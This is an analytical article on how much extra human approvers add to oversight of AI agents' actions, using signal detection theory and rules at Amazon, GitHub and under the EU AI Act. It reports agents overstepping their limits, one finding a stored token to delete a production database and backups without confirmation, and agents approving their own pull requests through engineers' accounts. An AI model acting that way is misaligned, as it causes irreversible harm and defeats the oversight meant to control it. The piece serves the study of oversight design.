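# Diminishing returns from adding more human approvers to an AI agent's actions

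## What is a second approver supposed to add?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other software. It can search and edit files, run commands, log in to accounts and call outside services, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. Because a mistaken action can do damage that text alone cannot, many organisations make the agent get a person's approval before it does anything consequential, and some require approval from two or more people. Security specialists call the two-person requirement dual authorisation, or two-person control, and it is much older than AI.

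A second approver is supposed to catch bad actions that the first one misses. If each approver independently misses one bad action in ten, the second should catch nine-tenths of those the first lets through. Real second approvers tend to catch fewer, because both approvers read the same information, find the same cases hard, and may look less closely when someone else is also checking.

### Approving an action

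On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and no human was asked to confirm the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that it took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. Some rental firms could find no record of the customers who came to collect their cars. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* cites an account on X by the founder, Jer Crane, who said the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the data.

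According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing products share an approval process in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person structured information about it, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found some form of run-time approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. Approving actions this way is tiring, since by their account a single request to tidy up a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts.

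In a milder case than PocketOS, a company might tell its agent to cut the cloud bill. The agent finds a database called "bookings_old" that no application has touched for ninety days and proposes deleting it. The approver's screen shows the command, the database's name, and buttons to approve or reject the deletion. The approver should say yes if the database is a forgotten copy, since deleting it saves money, but no if it holds the only record of last year's bookings, which the accountants will want in March. The command looks the same in both cases. Real prompts often give this little information. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), they show commands but not the effects on files, so a request to run a setup script looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

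### Two kinds of error

Here, a proposed action is harmful if a fully informed approver would reject it, and acceptable otherwise. Approving a harmful action is a *miss*, and the accountants lose their records. Rejecting an acceptable one is a *false rejection*, and the company keeps paying for a database nobody needs, or an engineer spends an afternoon proving that nobody needs it. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that are approved, and the false rejection rate is the share of acceptable actions that are rejected. To estimate the number of mistakes in a week, one also needs the *base rate*, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful.

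A miss rate alone is a poor measure of skill, since anyone can get it down to zero by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates skill from caution. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. Suppose the approver forms an impression of how dangerous each request is. Harmful requests look more dangerous on average than harmless ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between their averages. In the standard version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, both sets follow bell curves of equal width, and d′ is measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the approver cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

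The *criterion* is how strong the evidence of harm must be before the approver rejects. A higher criterion means fewer false rejections and more misses, a lower one the reverse, and neither alters d′. Where it ought to sit depends on the base rate and on what each kind of error costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. In the simplest case, where only errors carry a cost, the approver should reject once the evidence is more than

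$$\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false rejection}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

times as likely to come from a harmful action as from an acceptable one, with *p* the base rate. If one action in a hundred is harmful and a miss costs a thousand times as much as a false rejection, that comes to about 0.1. The approver should then say no even to some requests where the evidence favours "acceptable" by nearly ten to one. For a database with a tested backup a miss costs far less, and the approver can be correspondingly relaxed.

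### Combining verdicts

Two approvers need a rule for combining their answers. Under the *one-veto rule*, the action runs only if every approver accepts it, so any one of them can block it. Under majority approval, it runs if more than half accept. A majority of two is two, so the rules differ only when there are three or more approvers.

Two approvers can review requests in parallel or in sequence. In parallel approval, both people get the request at once. In sequential approval, the second person gets only what the first has accepted. If the approvers judge independently and either can block, the order doesn't change which actions run, but it does change the workload and the delay. Parallel approval requires two reviews of every request but takes only as long as the slower reviewer. Sequential approval spares the second person the requests the first has rejected, but the rest have to wait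 for both reviews in turn. The second person also knows that a colleague has already said yes, unless someone takes care to hide it.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Engineers make systems more reliable by adding spare components that can take over when one fails. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey give the usual figures in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, crediting the political scientist Scott Sagan: if one component fails with probability 1/10, two independent ones both fail with probability 1/100, and three all fail with probability 1/1,000.

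If each approver misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, two approvers will both miss 1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1), and three will all miss 0.1%. The share of harmful actions that every approver misses is called the *joint miss rate*. For *n* independent approvers who each have miss rate *m*, it is $m^n$.

Under the one-veto rule, adding approvers blocks more acceptable actions, because every approver has to accept an action before it can go ahead. If each approver wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable actions, two approvers block 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96% of them, and three block about 5.9%. In general, *n* approvers block a share of $1-(1-f)^n$, where *f* is the false rejection rate of one approver.

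Rates hide how lopsided this becomes when harmful actions are rare. Take 10,000 proposed actions of which 1%, or 100, are harmful:

| Approvers | Harmful actions that run (of 100) | Acceptable actions blocked (of 9,900) | Wrongly blocked actions added, per extra harmful action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 198 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 392 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 582 | 211 |

Returns diminish here even though the approvers are fully independent. Each new approver stops nine-tenths of the remaining harmful actions, but fewer remain each time, so the second stops nine and the third stops less than one, though the third blocks nearly as much legitimate work. If the approvers work in sequence, the second also sees harmful requests less often than the first. The first approver passes 9,712 requests, of which 10 are harmful, so the second sees a harmful one about once in 970 requests instead of once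 in 100.

Some of the pair's success comes from being stricter, which one person could be too. An approver who misses 10% and wrongly rejects 2% has a d′ of about 3.3. Suppose that person lowers the criterion until they wrongly block 3.96% of acceptable actions, as the pair does. On the equal-width bell curves, their miss rate falls from 10% to about 5.7%. The further drop to the pair's 1% requires a second, independent review.

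Under majority approval, with three independent approvers and the same individual error rates, a harmful action runs only if at least two approvers miss it, which happens 2.8% of the time. An acceptable action is blocked only if at least two wrongly reject it, which happens about 0.12% of the time. Majority approval therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single approver, but it takes three times the labour. It also lets through 28 times as many harmful actions as giving each of the three approvers a veto.

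The 10% and 2% are round numbers for illustration, and they are optimistic. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge twelve requests from an agent, half of them harmful. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests and wrongly rejected 8.3% of the acceptable ones. With the best of the four interfaces, which restated the user's original instructions and linked the request to the relevant earlier steps, they approved 24.2% of the harmful requests and wrongly rejected 14.2% of the acceptable ones. Pooled over participants, those figures put d′ at roughly 1.3 and 1.8, well below 3.3.

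The study is small, with twenty unpaid participants per interface, and its analysis is exploratory. Most of the harmful requests were also designed to be hard to detect, with nothing in the final step to reveal the harm. If we apply the same formulas to its results, two perfectly independent approvers with the conventional prompt would both miss about 30% of harmful actions, and together they would wrongly block 16% of acceptable ones. One approver with the best interface did better on both counts. Two independent approvers with the best interface would miss about 6% of harmful actions but block more than a quarter of acceptable ones.

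### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The multiplication rests on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent, meaning the second approver is no more likely to miss a harmful action when the first has missed it. This is doubtful in the database case. Both people see the name "bookings_old" and the ninety idle days, and neither sees the accountants. If one is misled by the name, the other probably will be too, so the joint miss rate for that sort of request stays close to the rate for one person.

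The other assumption is that nobody's effort changes when colleagues join. A pump works the same way whether or not there is a spare. The analogy fails for people because, as Cymek and colleagues point out, they know when they are sharing a task and may put less effort into it, which psychologists call social loafing.

Sagan raised both worries in his work on why extra guards can make a site less secure, calling them common-mode error and social shirking. He added a third, overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates adding guards to a simple security system. Its results support two of the three hypotheses, though a simulation can show only that a mechanism can work, not how often it does.

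Industry has mostly adopted the second check without settling the point. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed human checking in high-hazard industries such as nuclear power and found that confidence in two-person checks persists "despite a lack of evidence supporting their efficacy". They also found that the term covers different practices. In independent verification, one person confirms the state of a component at a different time and place from the person who set it. In peer-checking, two people stand together and agree on an action before one of them performs it. An organisation could describe either as having two people check, but only independent verification is much of an attempt to make the checks independent, which the multiplication requires.

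### Reasons other than mistakes

Catching errors is only one purpose of a two-person rule, and often not the main one. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute, presents dual authorisation for privileged commands as protection against insiders. The Missouri Office of Administration's guideline *Separation of Duties* gives the reasoning that malicious collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people don't become familiar enough to collude, and advises caution about requiring two approvers where safety may depend on an immediate response.

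A second approver can also guard against stolen accounts. An intruder with one engineer's login can approve anything that engineer can approve alone. If deleting a database requires approval from two accounts, the intruder must steal another or persuade an unsuspecting colleague to approve the deletion. This protection requires the second approver to be a different person, with a separate account, who would object to a request that nobody should be making. It matters little whether that person can tell a forgotten copy of a database from the only records of last year.

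A third purpose is to settle who is responsible for the decision. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, traces the practice to nineteenth-century finance and the transport of gold, and finds that companies renting out safe deposit boxes cared about liability as much as protection. A company that could show that its attendants never handled both keys was in a better position when a customer claimed a loss.

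None of these purposes depends on the approvers' miss rates multiplying, so a company may have good reason to keep requiring two signatures for database deletions even after finding that the second approver catches hardly any mistakes. But a second approver is little protection against someone who can coerce both. In 2004, robbers took relatives of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast hostage and forced the two men, who both had keys to the vault, to help them steal £26.5 million.

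To catch errors, a second approver must also be able to judge the action. NIST's separate control for system changes, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires both individuals to have the skills to determine whether a proposed change correctly implements what the organisation approved. Any authorised colleague who is online can supply a second signature on the deletion of "bookings_old", but judging whether the deletion is a mistake takes someone who knows what is in it or will find out.

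## Where must more than one person approve what an AI system does?

Amazon requires a second person's review for access to its live cloud systems. GitHub, the code-hosting service, requires a second person's review before its agent's code can be merged into any project that requires approvals. From December 2027, EU law will require two people to confirm a face-recognition camera's identification of someone before an organisation acts on it. These rules specify how many people must approve, but much less about what those people look at or whether the second one judges separately from the first.

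### Amazon's live systems

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a system that customers were using. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment the system ran in, causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays this account from the Financial Times, which cites four people familiar with the matter. By the same account, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave them the same permissions. A change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers could proceed without it.

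Amazon published a rebuttal around 20 February 2026, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It said the incident affected only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

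The two accounts differ on what was to blame, but neither includes a second person reviewing the deletion before it ran. If Kiro asked anyone, it asked the engineer running it.

Amazon's rebuttal names only one new safeguard, mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems, and doesn't specify what the peer reviews. A colleague might review each change before it runs, and would then see that the agent was about to delete something. Or a colleague might approve the engineer's request for access before the agent has proposed anything. Only a review of the change itself would have a second person check a deletion like Kiro's.

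Amazon's online shop had a run of outages in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, sets out competing claims about whether the company planned new approval requirements. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's technology, planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get AI-assisted changes signed off by engineers senior to them. Amazon replied that it had no such requirement. In its own statement, Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It adds that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in this case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

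Internal documents complicate this a little. Citing CNBC, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Treadwell wrote of introducing "controlled friction" into changes to the most important parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day rule that required two people to review an engineer's work before any code change to roughly 335 critical systems. The denial and the documents can both be accurate, because the rule covered every change to those systems rather than singling out engineers who use AI. The senior sign-off remains disputed, the two-reviewer rule rests on press accounts of internal documents, and Amazon's own statements confirm only the peer review at AWS.

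The disputed rule and the reported one would also have worked differently. A senior engineer is asked to review because they might know things about the system that the junior one does not. Two reviewers from the author's own team would not necessarily add knowledge, even though more people would check the change. None of the reports describes what either kind of reviewer would have seen on screen, or whether the second of the two would have known the first one's verdict.

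One of the March outages resembles the Kiro case in a way that matters for the arithmetic of extra approvers. According to the documents that NDTV cites, the shop lost 6.3 million orders on 5 March after someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Approvers can't catch what never reaches them. If a share *b* of harmful actions bypasses approval, and each of *n* independent approvers misses a share *m* of the rest, the share that runs is

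$$b+(1-b)\,m^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 5% and *m* is 10%. With one approver, 14.5% of harmful actions run. With two, about 6% do, and with three, 5.1%. At these rates, adding a third approver helps very little, and a company would gain much more by closing the bypass. Amazon's two incidents are evidence about bypasses, but not about how well a second approver does when someone asks for one.

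### Agent-written code on GitHub

Programmers on GitHub propose changes through a *pull request*, a set of edits that others can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the project's main code. A project can require a certain number of approvals before the merge. People cannot approve their own pull requests, but this rule is harder to apply when an agent writes the code at someone's request.

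When someone asks GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, for a pull request in a project that requires approvals, that person's approval does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Similarly, people who create automations, which set the agent to work on a schedule or in response to an event, can't approve the pull requests that result. The aim is to ensure an independent review before the merge, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*.

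The rule has an effect only if a project requires approvals. If the project requires one approval, agent-written code involves two people, the requester and a reviewer. If it requires none, a person still has to review and merge the agent's work, but the requester can do this.

The requester's approval should be discounted because checking a script against the request cannot reveal a mistake in the request itself. Suppose an engineer believes that any database untouched for ninety days is unneeded, and asks Copilot for a script that deletes such databases. Copilot writes exactly that, and the engineer is satisfied because the script matches the request. The script then deletes "bookings_old", which was still needed. Someone who had no part in the request might at least have asked what that database contained. The requester also wants the job finished, which makes them less likely to find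 reasons to stop it.

The requester's review is still a reasonable check on the agent, because nobody is better placed to notice that the agent has done something other than what was asked. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did best with the screen that restated the original instructions. However, the requester's review is a weak check on their own assumptions.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the person who invoked an agent is most often the only one to review its pull requests, whereas someone other than the author routinely reviews pull requests written by people. Whether independent review has become more or less common depends on whether one treats the agent as the author or as a tool. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it is an independent reviewer, and such review is now more common than it was for human-written code. GitHub's approval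 rule instead treats the agent as a tool and that person as the author, and by that count independent review has fallen sharply.

Other agents often do the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. Among those with any recorded review, the reviewers were:

| Reviewers | Agent-written | Human-written |
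|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Agents and people | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

A person visibly took part in reviewing roughly 30% of the agent-written pull requests, nearly the same as the 30.8% for human-written ones. About 71% of the agent-written ones had any review, human or automated. The 30% figure overstates the scrutiny, because about a quarter of the comments that people left on agent-written pull requests were commands steering an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. However, these figures would miss anyone who read a change carefully without leaving a trace.

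The second approver sees the changed lines and the discussion so far in the pull request. Results from the project's automated workflows, which often include its tests, normally appear only after someone with write access allows the workflows to run on the agent's code. Copilot's commits, the individual saved edits, link to a log of the agent's session and name the requester as co-author. The reviewer is a different person from the requester, but knows which colleague wanted the change and can usually read any earlier reviewer's verdict before giving another.

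In September 2026 GitHub also began letting its automated reviewer, Copilot code review, submit an approval that counts towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. The announcement doesn't address whether the reviewer can approve code that Copilot's own agent wrote. If it can, a project requiring one approval could merge agent-written code with the requester as the only human involved.

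Even without that feature, an approval shows only that an account approved. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London fintech start-up where Manji is technical lead. The company's coding agents had no GitHub identity of their own and acted through the engineers' accounts. During one period, all 263 merges into the main code passed the approval rule, but 71 of them rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, and nobody recorded which were which. Bashi AI has three engineers and one unusually heavy user of agents, so we can't infer from it how common this is elsewhere. But any firm whose agents use people's logins could have the same gap without its records showing it.

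### Identifications under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains a legally binding two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other bodily features, usually at a distance, with a database to identify them. The standard example is a camera that checks passers-by against a watchlist. The system supplies a name and people decide what to do about it, so it is not an agent in the sense of a program that runs commands.

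Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. This wording is from the text that DATUREX, a data-protection firm in Dresden, reproduces from the EU's official database. If a stadium's camera flags a visitor as someone on its banned list, two people must confirm the match before the stadium turns the visitor away. Either person can block the action by declining to confirm, so this is a one-veto rule, and it guards against acting on a false match.

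"Separately" is a stricter requirement than Amazon's statement or GitHub's rule. On a natural reading, two guards looking at one screen and agreeing with each other would not satisfy it. But the paragraph doesn't require that the second person be kept unaware of the first one's answer, or specify what either of them should see. In practice both will probably compare the same camera image with the same stored photograph. A later section covers how much better two people are than one at matching faces.

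A large exemption, reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*, covers systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A police force is therefore exempt only if such a law applies to it. Still, a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, and a government that finds the second check too burdensome can remove it by law.

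The rule also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start date for this class of system to 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private stadium that installs its cameras in 2026 and never significantly changes their design could therefore stay outside the rule indefinitely, while a police force with the same cameras would have until 2030, unless the law had exempted it by then.

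### How many approvers, and how many errors do they catch?

Amazon's guidance for customers who build agents on its cloud is not binding and does not set a fixed number of approvers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting agents read data without approval, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and applying stricter controls to riskier operations such as financial transactions or deleting data. Depending on the customer's policy, those controls may be one reviewer, several reviewers, or approval through a separate channel.

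The guidance says more about what approvers should see. It warns that showing them only the proposed action turns review into a formality, so they should also see the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the likely consequences. It also warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds an intermediate tier in which the agent acts and the operator is only notified. Both documents mention secondary reviewers, but as substitutes when the first reviewer doesn't answer in time, not as a second check. A reviewer may also approve a pattern of operations once, after which matching actions run without new approval.

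There is no known published figure for how many errors the second approver catches under Amazon's peer review, GitHub's approval rule or Article 14(5). The number would be hard to obtain on GitHub because the requester's approval doesn't count, so there may be no first verdict to compare with the reviewer's. Article 14(5) produces two verdicts, but only once the rule applies.

AWS advises customers to log every approval decision with the reviewer's identity and the time. Where two people review the same action, such a log would show how often the second rejects what the first accepted, but not how many harmful actions both accepted. Suppose the second reviewer rejects 20 actions in a year that the first accepted, and all 20 turn out to be harmful. The second reviewer caught 91% of the harmful actions the first missed if both accepted another 2, but only half if both accepted another 20.

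## How much of the gain survives when approvers' errors are correlated?

Without figures from Amazon, GitHub or the EU, a first estimate has to come from theory. Suppose two approvers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and half of the random variation in their impressions is common to both. About 3.2% of harmful actions will then get past both approvers, which is well below 10% but more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Each additional approver lowers the figure by less than the one before. Even if approvers pool everything they notice, they can't reduce misses below a certain level.

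### Shared noise and private noise

The theory began in hearing research, with models of a listener trying to detect a sound whose components arrive through several partly correlated channels. *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* (Sorkin and Dai, 1993) replaced the channels with people and worked out how well the best possible group could do. Their 1994 paper gives the formula, and *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* (Hays, 1995) goes through the steps.

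An approver's impression of a request reflects how dangerous the request is, plus noise. Some of the noise is shared. For example, the name "bookings_old" makes the deletion look safer to everyone who reads it. The rest is private, as when one approver is tired or another remembers the accountants asking about last year's figures. *Judgment correlation*, written rho or ρ, is the fraction of the noise variance that is shared. It is also the correlation between two approvers' impressions across requests that are either all harmful or all acceptable.

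Now let *m* equally able approvers average their impressions. Averaging doesn't change the distance between harmful and acceptable requests, which is still d′ if we set the variance of one approver's noise to 1. The private part of that variance, 1 − ρ, comes from noise that differs from person to person, so much of it cancels and only (1 − ρ)/*m* remains. The shared part, ρ, is the same in everyone's impression and doesn't cancel at all. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation of the remaining noise gives the group's sensitivity:

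$$d'_{\text{group}}=\frac{d'}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/m}}=d'\times\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{1+\rho(m-1)}}$$

With no shared noise, sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of approvers and never stops growing. With any shared noise, the private part shrinks towards nothing as *m* rises while ρ stays put, so the group can never exceed d′/√ρ. The table gives the number by which to multiply one approver's d′:

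| rho | 2 approvers | 3 approvers | 5 approvers | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.24 | unbounded |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.41 |

The same loss can be expressed as an *effective number of approvers*, m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)), which is the number of independent approvers who would do equally well. When ρ is 0.5, five approvers are worth 1.67 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two.

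The approver from the first section misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable ones. Suppose a group of such approvers pools its impressions and sets its criterion so that the group also wrongly rejects 2%. With rho at 0.5, two approvers would miss 3.6% of harmful actions, three would miss 2.1% and five would miss 1.2%. An unlimited number would still miss 0.39%, a rate that two independent approvers could match.

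In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued that if each voter is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. His result assumes independent votes. When voters share noise, a majority vote has the same ceiling as the average, d′/√ρ, however many people vote.

### Unequal approvers

The formula above assumes that everyone is equally good at the job. Hays also gives the version for unequal groups, in which each person's impression counts according to its worth:

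$$d'_{\text{group}}=\sqrt{\frac{m\,\mathrm{Var}(d')}{1-\rho}+\frac{m\,\bar{d'}^{\,2}}{1+\rho(m-1)}}$$

Here $\bar{d'}$ is the average of the members' d′ values and Var(d′) is their variance. In a pair, the second approver adds nothing when their d′ is rho times the first's. For example, if rho is 0.5 and the second approver is half as sensitive as the first, the group's d′ equals the first approver's. The second approver can still tell harmful from acceptable actions better than chance, but everything useful in their impression is already in the first approver's. An organisation that lets any authorised colleague give the second signature could easily end up with a pair close to this condition.

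Independence can also make up for a considerable lack of skill. A second approver who is only 60% as sensitive as the first, but whose noise is entirely separate, multiplies the group's d′ by 1.17, compared with 1.15 for an equally able second approver with a rho of 0.5. Hays cites Robin Hogarth, who studied how to combine opinions and similarly suggested in 1978 that adding someone who lowers the correlation may help a group even if that person is not the best judge available.

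### From impressions to yes or no

Approvers rarely average their impressions. They press "approve" or "reject", and the software counts the answers. For this we need a second measure, *miss correlation*, written phi or φ, which describes how far two approvers' misses coincide. If each misses a share *q* of harmful actions, the share that both miss is

$$q^2+\varphi\,q(1-q)$$

Two approvers who each miss a fraction *q* of bad actions would both miss *q*² of them if their errors were independent, and *q* if they always missed the same ones. The difference is *q*(1 − *q*), and phi is the fraction of it lost to correlation. With *q* at 10% and phi at 0.25, the joint miss rate is 1% plus a quarter of 9%, or 3.25%. The second approver therefore catches about two-thirds of what the first missed, compared with nine-tenths if their errors were independent.

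The same phi increases a pair's joint miss rate by a smaller proportion when individual miss rates are high. At the 24.2% miss rate that Hossain and colleagues found with their best interface, a phi of 0.25 would raise the joint miss rate only from about 6% to about 10%.

If the approvers have different miss rates, *q*₁ and *q*₂, the joint rate is

$$q_1q_2+\varphi\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

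Phi, the correlation between two approvers' misses, cannot reach 1 when their miss rates differ. If one approver misses 10% of bad actions and the other misses 30%, phi can be at most about 0.51, and at that value the weaker approver misses everything the stronger one misses. A phi of 0.5 can therefore mean that adding the weaker approver catches almost nothing more.

Phi and rho are easy to confuse, because both run from 0 to 1 and both describe agreement. But rho compares impressions, while phi compares verdicts. Two approvers can have nearly the same impression of a request and still land on opposite sides of their criterion, and phi then counts a disagreement. Under the bell curves of the standard theory, a rho of 0.5 produces these results:

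| One approver's miss rate | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with rho 0.5 | phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 1% | 3.2% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.12 |

Putting 0.5 into the phi formula by mistake would give a joint miss rate of 5.5% in the middle row, instead of 3.2%. The table also shows that phi falls as approvers get better, even though the shared fraction of their noise stays the same. Yet multiplying their individual miss rates becomes less accurate as they improve. The true joint miss rate is 1.3 times the independent figure in the top row and 13 times in the bottom one. So it would be a mistake to measure phi on difficult test cases, where people miss a lot, and apply it to routine work, where they miss little.

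This table repeats the first section's example, in which 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful and the one-veto rule applies. The new columns show the results when rho is 0.5 for every pair of approvers.

| Approvers | Harmful actions that run, independent | Harmful actions that run, rho 0.5 | Acceptable actions blocked, independent | Acceptable actions blocked, rho 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
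| 1 | 10 | 10 | 198 | 198 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 392 | 362 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 582 | 504 |

Correlation slightly reduces the number of acceptable actions that are blocked, because approvers whose errors are correlated tend to reject the same ones. It also makes a third approver more useful. The third stops 1.7 harmful actions when rho is 0.5 but only 0.9 when all approvers are independent, because a correlated pair misses more. So a disappointing second approver isn't by itself an argument against adding a third, although the third still stops far fewer harmful actions than the second.

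As in the independent case, some of the improvement comes from strictness alone. A single approver strict enough to block 362 acceptable actions would miss about 6.1% of harmful ones, so more than half of the drop in the miss rate from 10% to 3.2% could be achieved without adding approvers.

### What votes leave out

Suppose two approvers each feel slightly uneasy about deleting "bookings_old", but not enough to reject it. Their combined doubts might lead them to reject it if they talked, but if they only vote, the software records two approvals and the deletion goes ahead.

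This can let many more harmful actions through. The two independent approvers in the running example miss 1% of harmful actions when each has a veto. If they pooled their impressions instead, and blocked just as many acceptable actions, they would miss 0.15%.

*Signal-Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making* (Sorkin, Hays and West, 2001) compares voting rules in a model with independent members. Group sensitivity, d′, grows roughly as a power of group size. The exponent is 0.5 for the ideal group, which shares graded judgments, about 0.43 for simple majority voting and about 0.16 for unanimity. Doubling the group thus multiplies d′ by about 1.41, 1.35 or 1.12, respectively. Majority voting loses little of the benefit of extra members, while unanimity loses most of it. These exponents are approximate, and a pair can do better than 0.16 implies. The independent pair in the running example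 has a d′ of about 4.1, or 1.22 times one approver's.

In such models a group decides whether a signal is present, and under unanimity it says yes only if every member does. The one-veto rule, under which a single report of harm blocks an action, is also unanimity if we treat "this action is acceptable" as the signal, because every approver must report that signal before the action runs. Swapping the labels doesn't change d′, because the standard theory gives both bell curves the same width and the swap only mirrors them. The one-veto rule therefore has the same weakness as unanimity, which is that the outcome depends on the group's most extreme member. With five approvers, one approver's momentary alarm blocks an acceptable action however confident the other four are.

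People behave much as the model predicts. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998) gave each member of a group of five or seven a noisy display and had everyone vote on whether it contained a signal. The groups performed best under a simple majority and got worse as the required majority grew towards unanimity.

Some members also shifted their criterion. When the rule demanded more votes for "signal", they became readier to vote for one. Similarly, some approvers would become readier to accept an action once they knew that any colleague could block it. This is partly sensible, because otherwise a group with vetoes rejects too much, but it also lets more harmful actions through. Suppose one approver working alone wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable actions and misses 10% of harmful ones. If two such approvers, judging independently, relax until the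 pair wrongly blocks only 2%, each misses about 16% of harmful actions, and together they miss 2.4% instead of 1%. They are as careful and perceptive as before, but each needs stronger evidence to block an action. An organisation that multiplies the miss rates of people working alone would therefore overestimate what the pair catches.

With three or more approvers, majority approval is an alternative to letting any one approver veto an action. It let through more harmful actions in the first section's example, but only because it was more lenient. If three majority voters become strict enough to block as many acceptable actions as the veto rule does, they miss 0.04% of harmful actions, compared with 0.1% under the veto rule. But each voter must then reject nearly 15% of acceptable actions and rely on the other two to outvote these false alarms. People may not keep this up, particularly if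 they have to explain each rejection to a frustrated engineer.

A simple majority isn't always the best rule, either. In *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, individuals tune their own criterion to the consequences of error and to how common each state of the world is. The paper treats a simple majority as a special case and describes thresholds above or below half as "the rule rather than the exception". A company that would be ruined by missing a harmful action may well want to let fewer than half of its approvers block an action. The 1998 result concerns how well groups tell signals from noise, but the best rule for a given company also depends on how much harm its mistakes would do.

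### An experiment that set the correlation

Rho is hard to observe outside a laboratory because nobody can separate the shared noise in an approver's impression from the private noise. Sorkin, Hays and West avoided this problem in the first experiment of their 2001 paper by putting the shared noise into the displays. Hays describes the experiment at greater length.

Eight students at the University of Florida looked at screens with nine vertical gauges, each for about a third of a second. On half of the trials, the signal trials, the readings came from a distribution with a mean of 5. On the rest, the mean was 4. The experimenters made the task harder by widening the spread of the readings. Each student first did thousands of trials alone, then worked in groups of two, four, six or seven.

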